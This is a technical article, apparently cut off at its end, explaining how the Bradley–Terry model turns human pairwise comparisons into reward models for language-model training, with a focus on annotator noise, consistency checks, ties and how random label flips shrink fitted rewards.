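# Learning rewards from human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model: annotator noise, anonymous feedback and how to detect a distorted reward

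## How the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into rewards, and what it assumes

Learning rewards from human comparisons is a method for training AI systems on judgements that people can make more easily than they can explain. A developer shows a person, called an annotator, two options and asks which is better. The options are typically two responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt. From many such answers, the developer works out a reward for each option, a number that is higher for better options. The developer usually does this by training a reward model, in practice a neural network, that predicts the reward of any option, including options no annotator has seen. Turning comparisons into rewards requires a theory of how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise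 Comparison Data?*, call the predominant approach.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical comparison. In the prompt, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a polite draft apology with a new date. The other is advice to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The annotator picks the apology, and the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response become one record in the dataset.

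Developers use records of human comparisons late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three parts of late-stage training today, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Comparisons matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the comparisons using the same Bradley–Terry formula.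 Chatbot leaderboards also use the formula, with whole chatbots as the options. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons.

### The formula and the training loss

Write $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the rewards of two options. Under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability

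$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}=\sigma(r_a-r_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives something close to 0 or 1. Solving for the gap gives

$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1-P(a \succ b)}=r_a-r_b .$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of the choice, so under this model log odds and reward gap are the same quantity.

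Fitting runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the rewards are not, so one looks for the rewards under which the recorded labels were most probable. If comparison $k$ has chosen option $w_k$ and rejected option $l_k$, the probability of the whole dataset, its likelihood, is the product

$$L(r)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\sigma\left(r_{w_k}-r_{l_k}\right).$$

For a reward model with parameters $\theta$, which reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training minimises the average negative logarithm of the same product:

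$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(r_\theta(x_k,y_k^{\text{chosen}})-r_\theta(x_k,y_k^{\text{rejected}})\right).$$

The network is usually a language model with one small added layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. Lambert reports that developers most often train it for one pass through the data, because more passes cause overfitting.

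A label affects training more when it contradicts the network's prediction than when it confirms it. Suppose the network scores one response 2 points above another, which means it predicts an 88% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scored one. If the annotator does, the loss is 0.13; if not, it is 2.13. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the probability the network gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The contradicting label therefore has about seven times as much effect on the gap, whether the network was wrong or the annotator clicked the wrong button.

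### A worked example with three options

Let option A have reward 2, B reward 1 and C reward 0. A leads B by 1, so annotators choose A over B with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. The same is true of B over C. A leads C by 2, so they choose A over C with probability $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. The log odds for the two smaller steps add up to the log odds for A over C (1 + 1 = 2), although the percentages do not. The odds multiply, so two steps of about 2.72 to 1 give odds of about 7.39 to 1.

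*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts Jech's 1983 argument for why odds multiply like this. In his argument, A and C can each be compared only with B. A wins a round when A beats B and B beats C, C wins when both results go the other way, and mixed rounds are discarded. A wins 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%, of all rounds, and C wins 0.27 × 0.27, or 7%. A therefore wins 88% of the rounds that count, the same figure the formula gives.

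Additivity is also enough to produce the whole model, as Good showed in 1955. We can pick one option, C, and define every other option's reward as its log odds of being preferred to C. If log odds add along every chain, then the log odds of A being preferred to B must be A's reward minus B's, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The log odds around any closed loop of comparisons must then sum to zero, which gives a way to test the model. Additivity is a strong restriction, because ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have any probability, and the model has to reproduce all 45 probabilities with nine free numbers.

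Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every option's reward leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, so no number of labels can determine the overall level. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference option removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity is larger with language models because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. A reward of 3 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about medicine therefore doesn't establish that the cooking answer is better. Nor can the labels show that both responses to a prompt were bad. A trained network will still output some level for each prompt, but that level comes from its architecture, its initial weights and the rest of the training data, not from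 the comparisons on that prompt.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but rescaling the rewards changes them. Doubling all three rewards, for example, would raise A's 73% against B to 88%. A gap of one unit means odds of 2.72 to 1, so a fitted gap measures how far apart two options are relative to the randomness in people's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) says that dependence on differences makes the reward "scale-free", which is imprecise because only the zero point is arbitrary.

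### Why the fit reproduces each option's total wins

Some of what the fitted rewards do follows from the likelihood alone, whether or not the model is true. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times annotators chose option $i$ over option $j$, let $m_{ij}=c_{ij}+c_{ji}$ be the number of times they compared the two, and write $p_{ij}$ for $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i<j}\left[c_{ij}\log p_{ij}+c_{ji}\log p_{ji}\right].$$

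The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so changing the reward of option $i$ changes the log-likelihood at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i}=\sum_{j}\left[c_{ij}(1-p_{ij})-c_{ji}\,p_{ij}\right]=\sum_j c_{ij}-\sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

At the maximum this rate is zero for every option, so the two sums on the right are equal. The first is the number of comparisons that $i$ won, and the second is the number of wins expected under the fitted rewards.

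Suppose annotators compare every pair the same number of times, $m$. Then option $i$ wins $m\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ comparisons. Adding the constant $\sigma(r_i-r_i)=\tfrac12$ to the sum gives $\sum_j\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, which is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every option. So an option with more wins has a higher reward, and the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which is their Borda count.

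The fit uses only each item's total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 correspond to A beating B 73 times, B beating C 73 times and A beating C 88 times. If A instead beats B 90 times, B beats C 90 times and A beats C only 71 times, A still has 161 wins, B 100 and C 39, so the fitted rewards are again 2, 1 and 0. But under the model, the log odds of A beating C should equal the log odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In the second data set that sum is about 4.4, while the log odds of A beating C are about 0.9. Someone who looks only at the fitted rewards would miss this evidence that the model is wrong. Hamilton and colleagues trace the general result to Bühlmann and Huber, who proved in 1963 that win totals contain all the information in the data about the rewards only if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

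When some pairs are compared more often than others, an option's reward need not follow its raw win rate. An option that met only weak rivals can win most of its comparisons and still rightly earn a lower reward than one that won half its comparisons against strong rivals. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real choice probabilities (a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another), averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the data contain them. If the model is true, so that one reward can explain the choices, these proportions do not matter with enough data. Otherwise, a developer who collects a different mix of pairs from the same annotators gets a different reward.

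In most language datasets, annotators compare each response exactly once. Fitting a separate reward to each response then fails, because a response that never loses has no finite best reward, as raising it always increases the likelihood. Sun and colleagues describe a solution that statisticians were already using in the 1970s, which is to compute the reward from features of the response, so that what the model learns from one response carries over to similar ones. Win matching then holds for features instead of individual responses. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is length. If the responses annotators chose are 40 words longer on average than those they rejected, the best-fitting reward predicts choices that are also 40 words longer on average, whether annotators valued the extra words or something that tends to accompany them. The last layer of a neural reward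 model is also a weighted sum, over features the network has learned, but a single pass of training matches these features only approximately.

### From Thurstone to Luce

The Bradley–Terry model is older than its name. In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. The same observer, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, gives different answers. Thurstone therefore supposed that each specimen produces a fluctuating impression on a mental scale and that the observer reports whichever impression is higher. If the fluctuations follow a normal curve, the share of judgements in favour of one specimen gives the distance between the two average impressions. Around the same time, Ernst Zermelo arrived at what is now the Bradley–Terry formula while working on chess ratings.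 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from a principle about choice. Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. For example, if people choose tea twice as often as coffee, they still do when juice is also offered. Many authors therefore call the model "Bradley–Terry–Luce". In 1967 Thompson and Singh connected Luce's work to Thurstone's. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's version. If it is the strongest of many stimuli, it typically follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail to the right, and the difference between two independent Gumbel impressions gives exactly the logistic formula. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two curves usually give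 very similar fitted results, so the choice between them matters little in practice.

### The assumptions, one at a time

The method works when people choose as the model assumes. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated an annotator who followed the formula exactly and trained a small network on 32,768 of the annotator's comparisons between points on a line. The network closely recovered the annotator's preferences. The researchers add that whether real people choose this way is an empirical question. That question has several parts, because the formula and its likelihood combine separate assumptions.

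The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one reward per response can account for every choice, whoever is judging and whatever the response is compared with. Raheja and Pochhi list two familiar ways this assumption can fail. People's choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) when a different quality decides each pair. Annotators can also want different things, with one preferring brevity and another thoroughness.

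The model assumes that every annotator is equally reliable on every pair. One can write an annotator's reliability as a multiplier $\beta$ on the reward gap, so that the chance of choosing $a$ becomes $\sigma(\beta(r_a-r_b))$. An ordinary annotator has $\beta=1$, one who clicks at random has $\beta=0$, and one who has misread the instructions and marks the worse response has a negative $\beta$. The standard loss sets $\beta$ to 1 for all of them. It also sets $\beta$ to 1 for every task, which treats two long computer programs as being as easy to tell apart as two short greetings with the same reward gap. Thurstone originally let judgments fluctuate more for some items than for others. He allowed equal fluctuations only as the simplest special case and warned against assuming them without an experimental test.

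The model assumes that judgements are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied in the likelihood. A thousand labels from ten people, a hundred each, then count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. But if one of the ten dislikes bullet points, that dislike affects all hundred of that person's labels. The fitted reward may still be about right if different people's quirks cancel out, though this is much less reliable with ten people than with a thousand. Error bars computed from the standard likelihood will also be too narrow.

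Annotators may misjudge responses, but their errors must not lean the same way across the whole group if the fitted reward is to express the intended preference, meaning the judgement that the designer wants the reward to reflect. Suppose all annotators overrate confident writing, so that each response receives a bonus $b$ for its tone on top of the reward $r$ that the designer intended. The log odds become $(r_a+b_a)-(r_b+b_b)$, and the fit returns $r+b$. This reward explains the annotators' choices but does not express the intended preference. No check on how well the formula fits the labels can detect the problem, because the labels satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and their log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

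The Bradley–Terry model assumes that presentation order has no effect, so it gives the same probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ whether $a$ appears first or second. If annotators tend to favour the response they read first, the log odds need an extra term, becoming $r_a-r_b+\delta$ when $a$ comes first and $r_a-r_b-\delta$ when it comes second. Without this term, if a dataset usually shows one system's responses first, the fitted rewards for that system will include part of $\delta$.

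### Where the randomness comes from

The formula predicts that 73% of choices go to A over B. This could mean that one person chooses A 73% of the time or that 73% of people choose A every time. Sun and colleagues point out that the same model follows from either interpretation. In both, an annotator prefers $a$ when $r_a+\varepsilon_a>r_b+\varepsilon_b$, where the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. These terms are redrawn for each choice under the first interpretation and drawn once per person under the second.

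The randomness in annotators' choices can be explained in two ways. In the account that Sun and colleagues treat as canonical for preference data, every response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the true values and biases together determine the annotator's choice. Randomness enters only when the developer picks an annotator from the population. In the other account, a person's impression of a response wavers, so the same person might answer differently at another time. Dumoulin and colleagues take this view when they describe reward learning as recovering one annotator's "implicit preference distribution".

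Thurstone had already separated the two situations. In Case I, a single observer judges each pair many times, while in Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once. The normal curve was part of how Thurstone defined the mental scale for a single observer, but for a group it became an assumption about people, safe enough for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition. Thurstone thought it acceptable unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Annotators who judge a chatbot's answers on politics or medical risk, or even on how long an answer should be, look a lot like such a group.

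The same reward gap means different things under the two accounts. If people waver, a gap of 1 between A and B means that A is somewhat better but the difference is hard to see, so more careful annotators or more time would raise the 73%. If people differ, it means that 27% of the population firmly prefers B, and no amount of care will change their answer.

The assumption of additive log odds also becomes harder to defend when people differ. If everyone has a fixed, consistent ranking of A, B and C, with 73% preferring A to B and 73% preferring B to C, the share who prefer A to C can be anywhere from 46%, the smallest possible overlap between the two majorities, to 100%. At the bottom of that range, 54% prefer C to A despite the clear majorities for A over B and B over C. Bradley–Terry predicts that 88% prefer A to C, but consistent rankings alone don't imply this figure. It follows only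 if personal biases have the particular distribution that the model assumes.

An ordinary preference dataset, with one label per pair, cannot show which account is right, because annotators who waver and annotators who disagree with each other produce the same data. Telling them apart requires showing the same pair to several people and to the same person more than once.

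## Measuring how consistent the annotators are

When 73% of recorded choices favour response A over response B, repeating the question can show whether individual annotators waver or hold firm, opposing views. Write $p_i$ for the chance that annotator $i$ picks A, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_i$ over annotators. If annotator $i$ judges the pair twice and the earlier answer doesn't influence the later one, the two answers match with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. Answers from two annotators picked at random match with probability $\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. Averaged over annotators, the difference is

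$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement with others}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

If every annotator has $p_i=0.73$, annotators agree with each other 61% of the time, and with their own earlier answers equally often. If 73% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B, they still agree with each other 61% of the time, but they always agree with their own earlier answers. A changed answer doesn't prove carelessness, because an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly will contradict an earlier answer 39% of the time when the reward gap is 1.

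### Checks to build into data collection

The cheapest way to measure how often annotators agree with themselves is to show them some earlier pairs again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) advise repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a later session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between, so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job. The developer must also record which labels came from the same person. These linked labels are also useful for learning about a population.

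Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even 20 give only a rough estimate. For someone whose true self-agreement is 80%, the measured figure could easily be anywhere from 62% to 98%. Many annotators also label too few comparisons to include that many repeats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators for 40,476 comparisons with three to five labels each, or roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. In a project like that, repeats can measure the consistency of the workforce as a whole but not of each annotator.

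Showing an annotator the same pair in both orders detects a habit of favouring one position, but it requires a repeat judgement. Randomising the order requires no extra judgements and stops such a habit from favouring one system. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated how similar two responses were, repeated some pairs after a delay and in reversed order, and reports that every repeat rating came within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Neither the delay nor the order therefore had much effect. Had the ratings changed, the researchers could not have told which was responsible, so it is safer to repeat some pairs in the original order as well. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which 46 of 48 judgements correctly gave the highest similarity score. In a preference task, an annotator who strongly prefers one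 of two identical responses is probably not reading them.

Rewording a prompt or an instruction without changing its meaning shows whether answers depend on the phrasing. If different annotators see different versions, this needs no extra labels, only someone to write the versions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the writing takes two to four hours of skilled work per 1,000 pairs, but that is about ten seconds a pair, which looks far too low. Rewording can easily change the meaning by accident. For instance, asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues put the total overhead of using both repeats and rewordings at 15–25%.

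Overlap, where several people label the same pair, is the most expensive check, because three labels per pair cost three times as much as one. A developer can reduce the cost by using overlap on only a sample of pairs. Overlap measures how much annotators disagree, but not why. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous items, unsure annotators, genuine differences of opinion and questions with several right answers among the possible causes.

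### What a tie means

Without a "no preference" option, an annotator who has no preference must in effect choose at random, and the dataset records that choice as a preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless left the option out to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. When they averaged the labels on each pair, 22% of pairs were still tied, and they excluded these from training.

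Allowing ties creates a different problem, because people disagree about when to use them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five volunteers judged the same 120 pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreement came from different thresholds for calling a tie. The researchers had not asked for reasons. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators also disagreed mostly about ties. They gave different verdicts on 30% of 209 pairs but chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

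The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so developers often count it as half a win for each side, which pulls the two rewards together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this practice for chatbot leaderboards, where 30–40% of votes in their three datasets were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1, but it made little difference how close the two chatbots' ratings were. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1–3% on average. Two chatbots of very different ability can both answer an easy question correctly, so a draw there is weak evidence that the chatbots are equal. It is better evidence that the two answers are about equally good, which is what matters for training a reward model.

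Separate buttons for "about equal", "both bad" and "cannot judge" would preserve more of this information. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered the first two on a platform where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Of 20,832 votes, 1,746 were ties and 587 were "both bad".

### Agreement rates in real datasets

Zhao and colleagues also measured both kinds of agreement, using 400 comparisons by researchers with an hour's training. When experts repeated a comparison after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the original verdict 82% of the time. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with a second expert was smaller in healthcare (91% and 87%) than in the humanities and social sciences (96% and 78%). If memory did not inflate the self-agreement figures,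 experts in those fields disagreed mainly because they had different standards, and more careful reading would not have changed much.

Ordinary users were less consistent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". With so few repeats, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The Bradley–Terry model does, however, predict more reversals when the reward gap is smaller. In response, the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which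 made the test less noisy but also easier.

Some published agreement figures make annotators look more consistent than they are. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair, and on average 74.1% of them side with the majority. Random choices would give 68.75%, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The published breakdown of close and clear votes implies that two designers agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

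Filtering has an even larger effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, computed after keeping the three labels per pair that agreed most and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. Kappa, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises wide disagreements more than narrow ones. The earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the same kind of filtering, and 0.878 after also dropping pairs whose labels averaged to no preference. For the helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. With only two options and five annotators, at least three labels always match, so keeping the three most similar would give perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. The HelpSteer scale has six grades, which weakens this effect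 without removing it. Filtering may still improve the training data, but the raw 0.489 is the figure that describes how much the *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators agreed.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough repeat study of pairwise choices, though it did not involve language models. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two experiments, 82 people attended up to ten sessions over two weeks and saw six of the pairs repeatedly, with the patients' sides swapped at random. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones, even though the more popular patient in the controversial pairs got only 53–72% of the choices.

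On the pair that divided participants most evenly, the published averages and spreads imply that two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time and answers from two different people about 50%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people, and the rest from people changing their own answers. Participants in this experiment had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks don't explain the changes. People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult.

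### Why high agreement does not prove a label right

Agreement depends on which pairs the developer chose. The kidney study would have reported near-perfect consistency if it had used only the uncontroversial pairs. An agreement rate measured on easy choices can't be compared with one measured on close calls.

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite results from Search Arena, a similar voting platform for chatbots with web search, where users favoured answers with more citations. In a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for citations, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Users were rewarding citations almost regardless of whether they supported the text, and more voters with the same habit would only have made the result look more certain. By contrast, the researchers who voted on SciArena rewarded supporting citations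 (0.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154).

Averages over a large group can be highly reproducible even when individuals barely agree. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and found reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in its two conditions. If any two annotators' labels correlated at only 0.2, the averages of two groups of 150 such annotators would still correlate at 0.97. Both halves share any bias of the whole group, so high reliability shows that there were enough labels to estimate the group's average precisely, but not whether that average is the intended preference.

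Self-agreement has the same weakness. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can pass every repeat check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing whether the same item works differently for different groups.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. To look for the same pattern in AI training data, they reanalysed two datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

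They used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as the same item. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and people can reasonably score different responses differently. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and get 55%. The 673 PluriHarms pairs of ratings cover just seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other.

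The cleanest cases in PRISM are 44 in which someone gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion and responds because the task requires it. They put 25 cases here, including a person who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They would exclude such labels or give them less weight.
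- A constructed preference is a judgement that someone puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. There were 14 of these. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps seeing it as balanced and then as evasive. Here they would improve the question and interpret the labels with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who didn't read the response. In one of the four cases, a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
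- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled. The one example was a chatbot agreeing with a political statement, which got 63 and 85. These labels are the ones to train on.

The proportions are weaker evidence than the examples. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores had changed, so these cases don't show how often identical items get different scores. The classification also depends on a judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but the sorting rule made that outcome very likely.

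The evidence on rewording comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that one researcher judged equivalent. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The average rating for this pair also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The equivalence of that pair is debatable, since only one version ruled out exploiting the weaknesses. With enough annotators, individual shifts in opposite directions tend to cancel in a fitted reward, but a wording that lowers the group's average will lower the reward however many people answer.

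### Inconsistency and milder harm ratings

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator a score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm. The score is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme, divided by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A score near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

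Annotators with higher ratios gave milder harm ratings on average (correlation −0.65). The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. The researchers report that filtering out the high-ratio annotators flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. If the ratio measures unreliability, then unreliable annotators are making the labels too lenient, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't correct this.

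But the ratio is a doubtful measure of unreliability, because it doesn't test whether people would give the same answer again. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme can have a high ratio, while someone who reacts only to the topic will have a low one. The flips are also hard to interpret, because some prompts near the cutoff would probably change label with almost any change of panel. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the low-ratio half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they came only from the high-ratio half.

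It is also unclear how far these findings apply to pairwise comparisons. If an annotator scores everything 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday, the ratings are inconsistent but the choices between responses stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They did not test whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a trained reward model.

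### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that statisticians can already handle inconsistent answers. A developer can extend the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator, or with extra terms for difficult items, and estimate from the data which labels to trust. They reply that the four types need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some, provided the wording stays fixed. Treating the two as different amounts of noise loses that distinction. They add that the errors they found lean towards leniency, which a standard noise model doesn't account for.

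The formula can indeed be extended. A reliability of 0 already represents a non-attitude, and an extra term in the log odds could represent the effect of a wording that makes a request seem less harmful. But the developer still needs data to estimate these quantities. If every prompt appears in only one wording, no model can separate the effect of the wording from a real difference in reward.

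## Working out what random mistakes do to the fitted reward

Random mistakes favour neither response. Some cancel out once there are enough labels, but others leave a distortion in the fitted reward that more labels of the same kind never remove. The outcome depends on how the chance of a mistake changes with the reward gap.

### Equal unreliability only rescales the reward

Suppose every annotator has the same reliability $\beta$, the multiplier on the reward gap. The log odds on every pair are then $\beta$ times the true gap, so they still add up along any chain of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore fits these labels perfectly, and with enough of them the fitted rewards are $\beta r$. If $\beta=0.5$, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0.

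This is harmless for some uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Halving every score doesn't change the pick, and Sun and colleagues point out that no order-preserving transformation does. RLHF is more sensitive to scale, because the training algorithm usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the rewards shrink by half, the penalty doubles relative to them. Halving the penalty's weight cancels this effect, and developers have to tune that weight anyway.

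Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels needed. The information each label gives about a small reward gap is proportional to $\beta^2$, so annotators with $\beta=0.5$ must supply about four times as many labels as annotators with $\beta=1$ for the same precision.

### A uniform flip rate shrinks large gaps most

Now suppose annotators choose as the formula predicts, but each recorded label has the same chance $e$ of being the opposite of their choice, perhaps because of misclicks. A label favours $a$ if the annotator chose $a$ and no flip occurred, or chose $b$ and one did:

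$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p .$$

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, start from the same equation but let $e$ differ from pair to pair. With a constant $e$, a true gap $\Delta$ produces log odds of

$$\tilde\Delta=\log\frac{(1-e)\exp(\Delta)+e}{e\exp(\Delta)+1-e}.$$

| True gap | Log odds at $e=0.05$ | Log odds at $e=0.1$ | Log odds at $e=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
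| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Upper limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Random flips at rate $e$ multiply very small reward gaps by $1-2e$ and shrink larger gaps proportionally more. The fitted gap can't exceed $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$. At a 10% flip rate, a response that every annotator prefers still loses 10% of its recorded comparisons, so its fitted gap is at most $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether a response is much better or overwhelmingly better.

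Random mistakes also stop the log odds from adding up across pairs. With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and $e=0.1$, the log odds of A over B and B over C sum to 1.55, but the log odds of A over C are 1.42, so no set of rewards can match all three pairs. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards converge to 1.47, 0.74 and 0. These overstate the advantage of A over C in the recorded labels and understate the other two. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, because it only brings the fit closer to the same values.

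### Random clickers look like flipped labels

Suppose half the annotators follow the formula and the other half click at random. Without any record of who gave which label, the chance that a label favours $a$ is

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.25+0.5\,p,$$

which is the flip equation with $e=0.25$. A workforce in which everyone's labels flip 25% of the time produces exactly the same anonymous data. So does one in which three quarters of the annotators are ordinary and a quarter always mark the option they think is worse.

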